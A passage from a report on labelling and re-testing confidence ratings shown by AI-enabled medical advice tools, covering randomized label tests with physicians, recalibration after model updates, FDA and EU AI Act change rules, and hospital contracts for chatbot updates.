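The draft label therefore needs a randomized test. One group of physicians would see "95%" alone, another would see it with the line about the 60 test answers, and a third would see no rating. If the line led physicians to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice, it would be worth including. If the group without a rating did best, the manufacturer should remove the rating instead of adding text to explain it.

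Such a test would also provide evidence of the oversight that the AI Act requires. A notice about automation bias may keep physicians aware of the problem, but Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and awareness alone does not show that it is.

### Re-testing and relabelling after an update

A label can become wrong as soon as the model changes, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose an update raises the number of right answers in the 100 test cases from 74 to 78, but the model now rates most answers "95%":

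| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 74 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Right answers rated "95%" | 48 of 60 (80%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Right answers with lower ratings | 26 of 40 (65%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Errors rated "95%" | 12 of 26 | 20 of 22 |

The line about "95%" would still be nearly correct, but a physician who checks only the lower-rated answers would now miss 20 errors instead of 12. A manufacturer that re-tested only accuracy would report an improvement and overlook the harm. The manufacturer needs to repeat the calibration and discrimination measurements and update every figure on the label, even those that seem unlikely to have changed.

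Sixty answers are too few to monitor the "95%" rating reliably. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% by the usual standards, the tester would need about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.8(0.2) + 0.7(0.3)}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

answers with that rating from each version. Few hospitals could collect so many quickly, so the manufacturer should test an update before releasing it.

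FDA's draft notes that in the United States, a new version or model of a device subject to the agency's identification rules needs a new unique device identifier. The identifier helps a hospital trace which version it has, but does not show the physician that the confidence ratings now behave differently. For a device that FDA reviews, the manufacturer can also propose a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that if FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new premarket application. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* notes that the 2025 draft encourages these plans. For a tool that displays confidence, the plan should include limits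 for calibration and discrimination as well as accuracy.

In the European Union, a manufacturer may need its notified body's approval for a change that affects safety or performance, and revised instructions must include their date and an identifier. The AI Act will require instructions to describe changes planned at the time of the original assessment, and will require a new assessment after a substantial modification.

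Such plans are harder to follow when a vendor builds its product on another company's model. If that company replaces or withdraws the model, the vendor may have little time to test the new one. The vendor should use a fixed version of the model where possible and keep running the old version until it has tested the replacement.

For products outside the device rules, hospitals must secure these protections themselves. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises health care providers to review their software agreements, because many capabilities will now depend on contracts instead of certification. A contract for the headache chatbot could require notice before a model change, a version number on the screen and new test results for each confidence level. It could also let the hospital switch off the rating but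 keep the answers until those results arrive, so that clinicians do not see an untested "95%".
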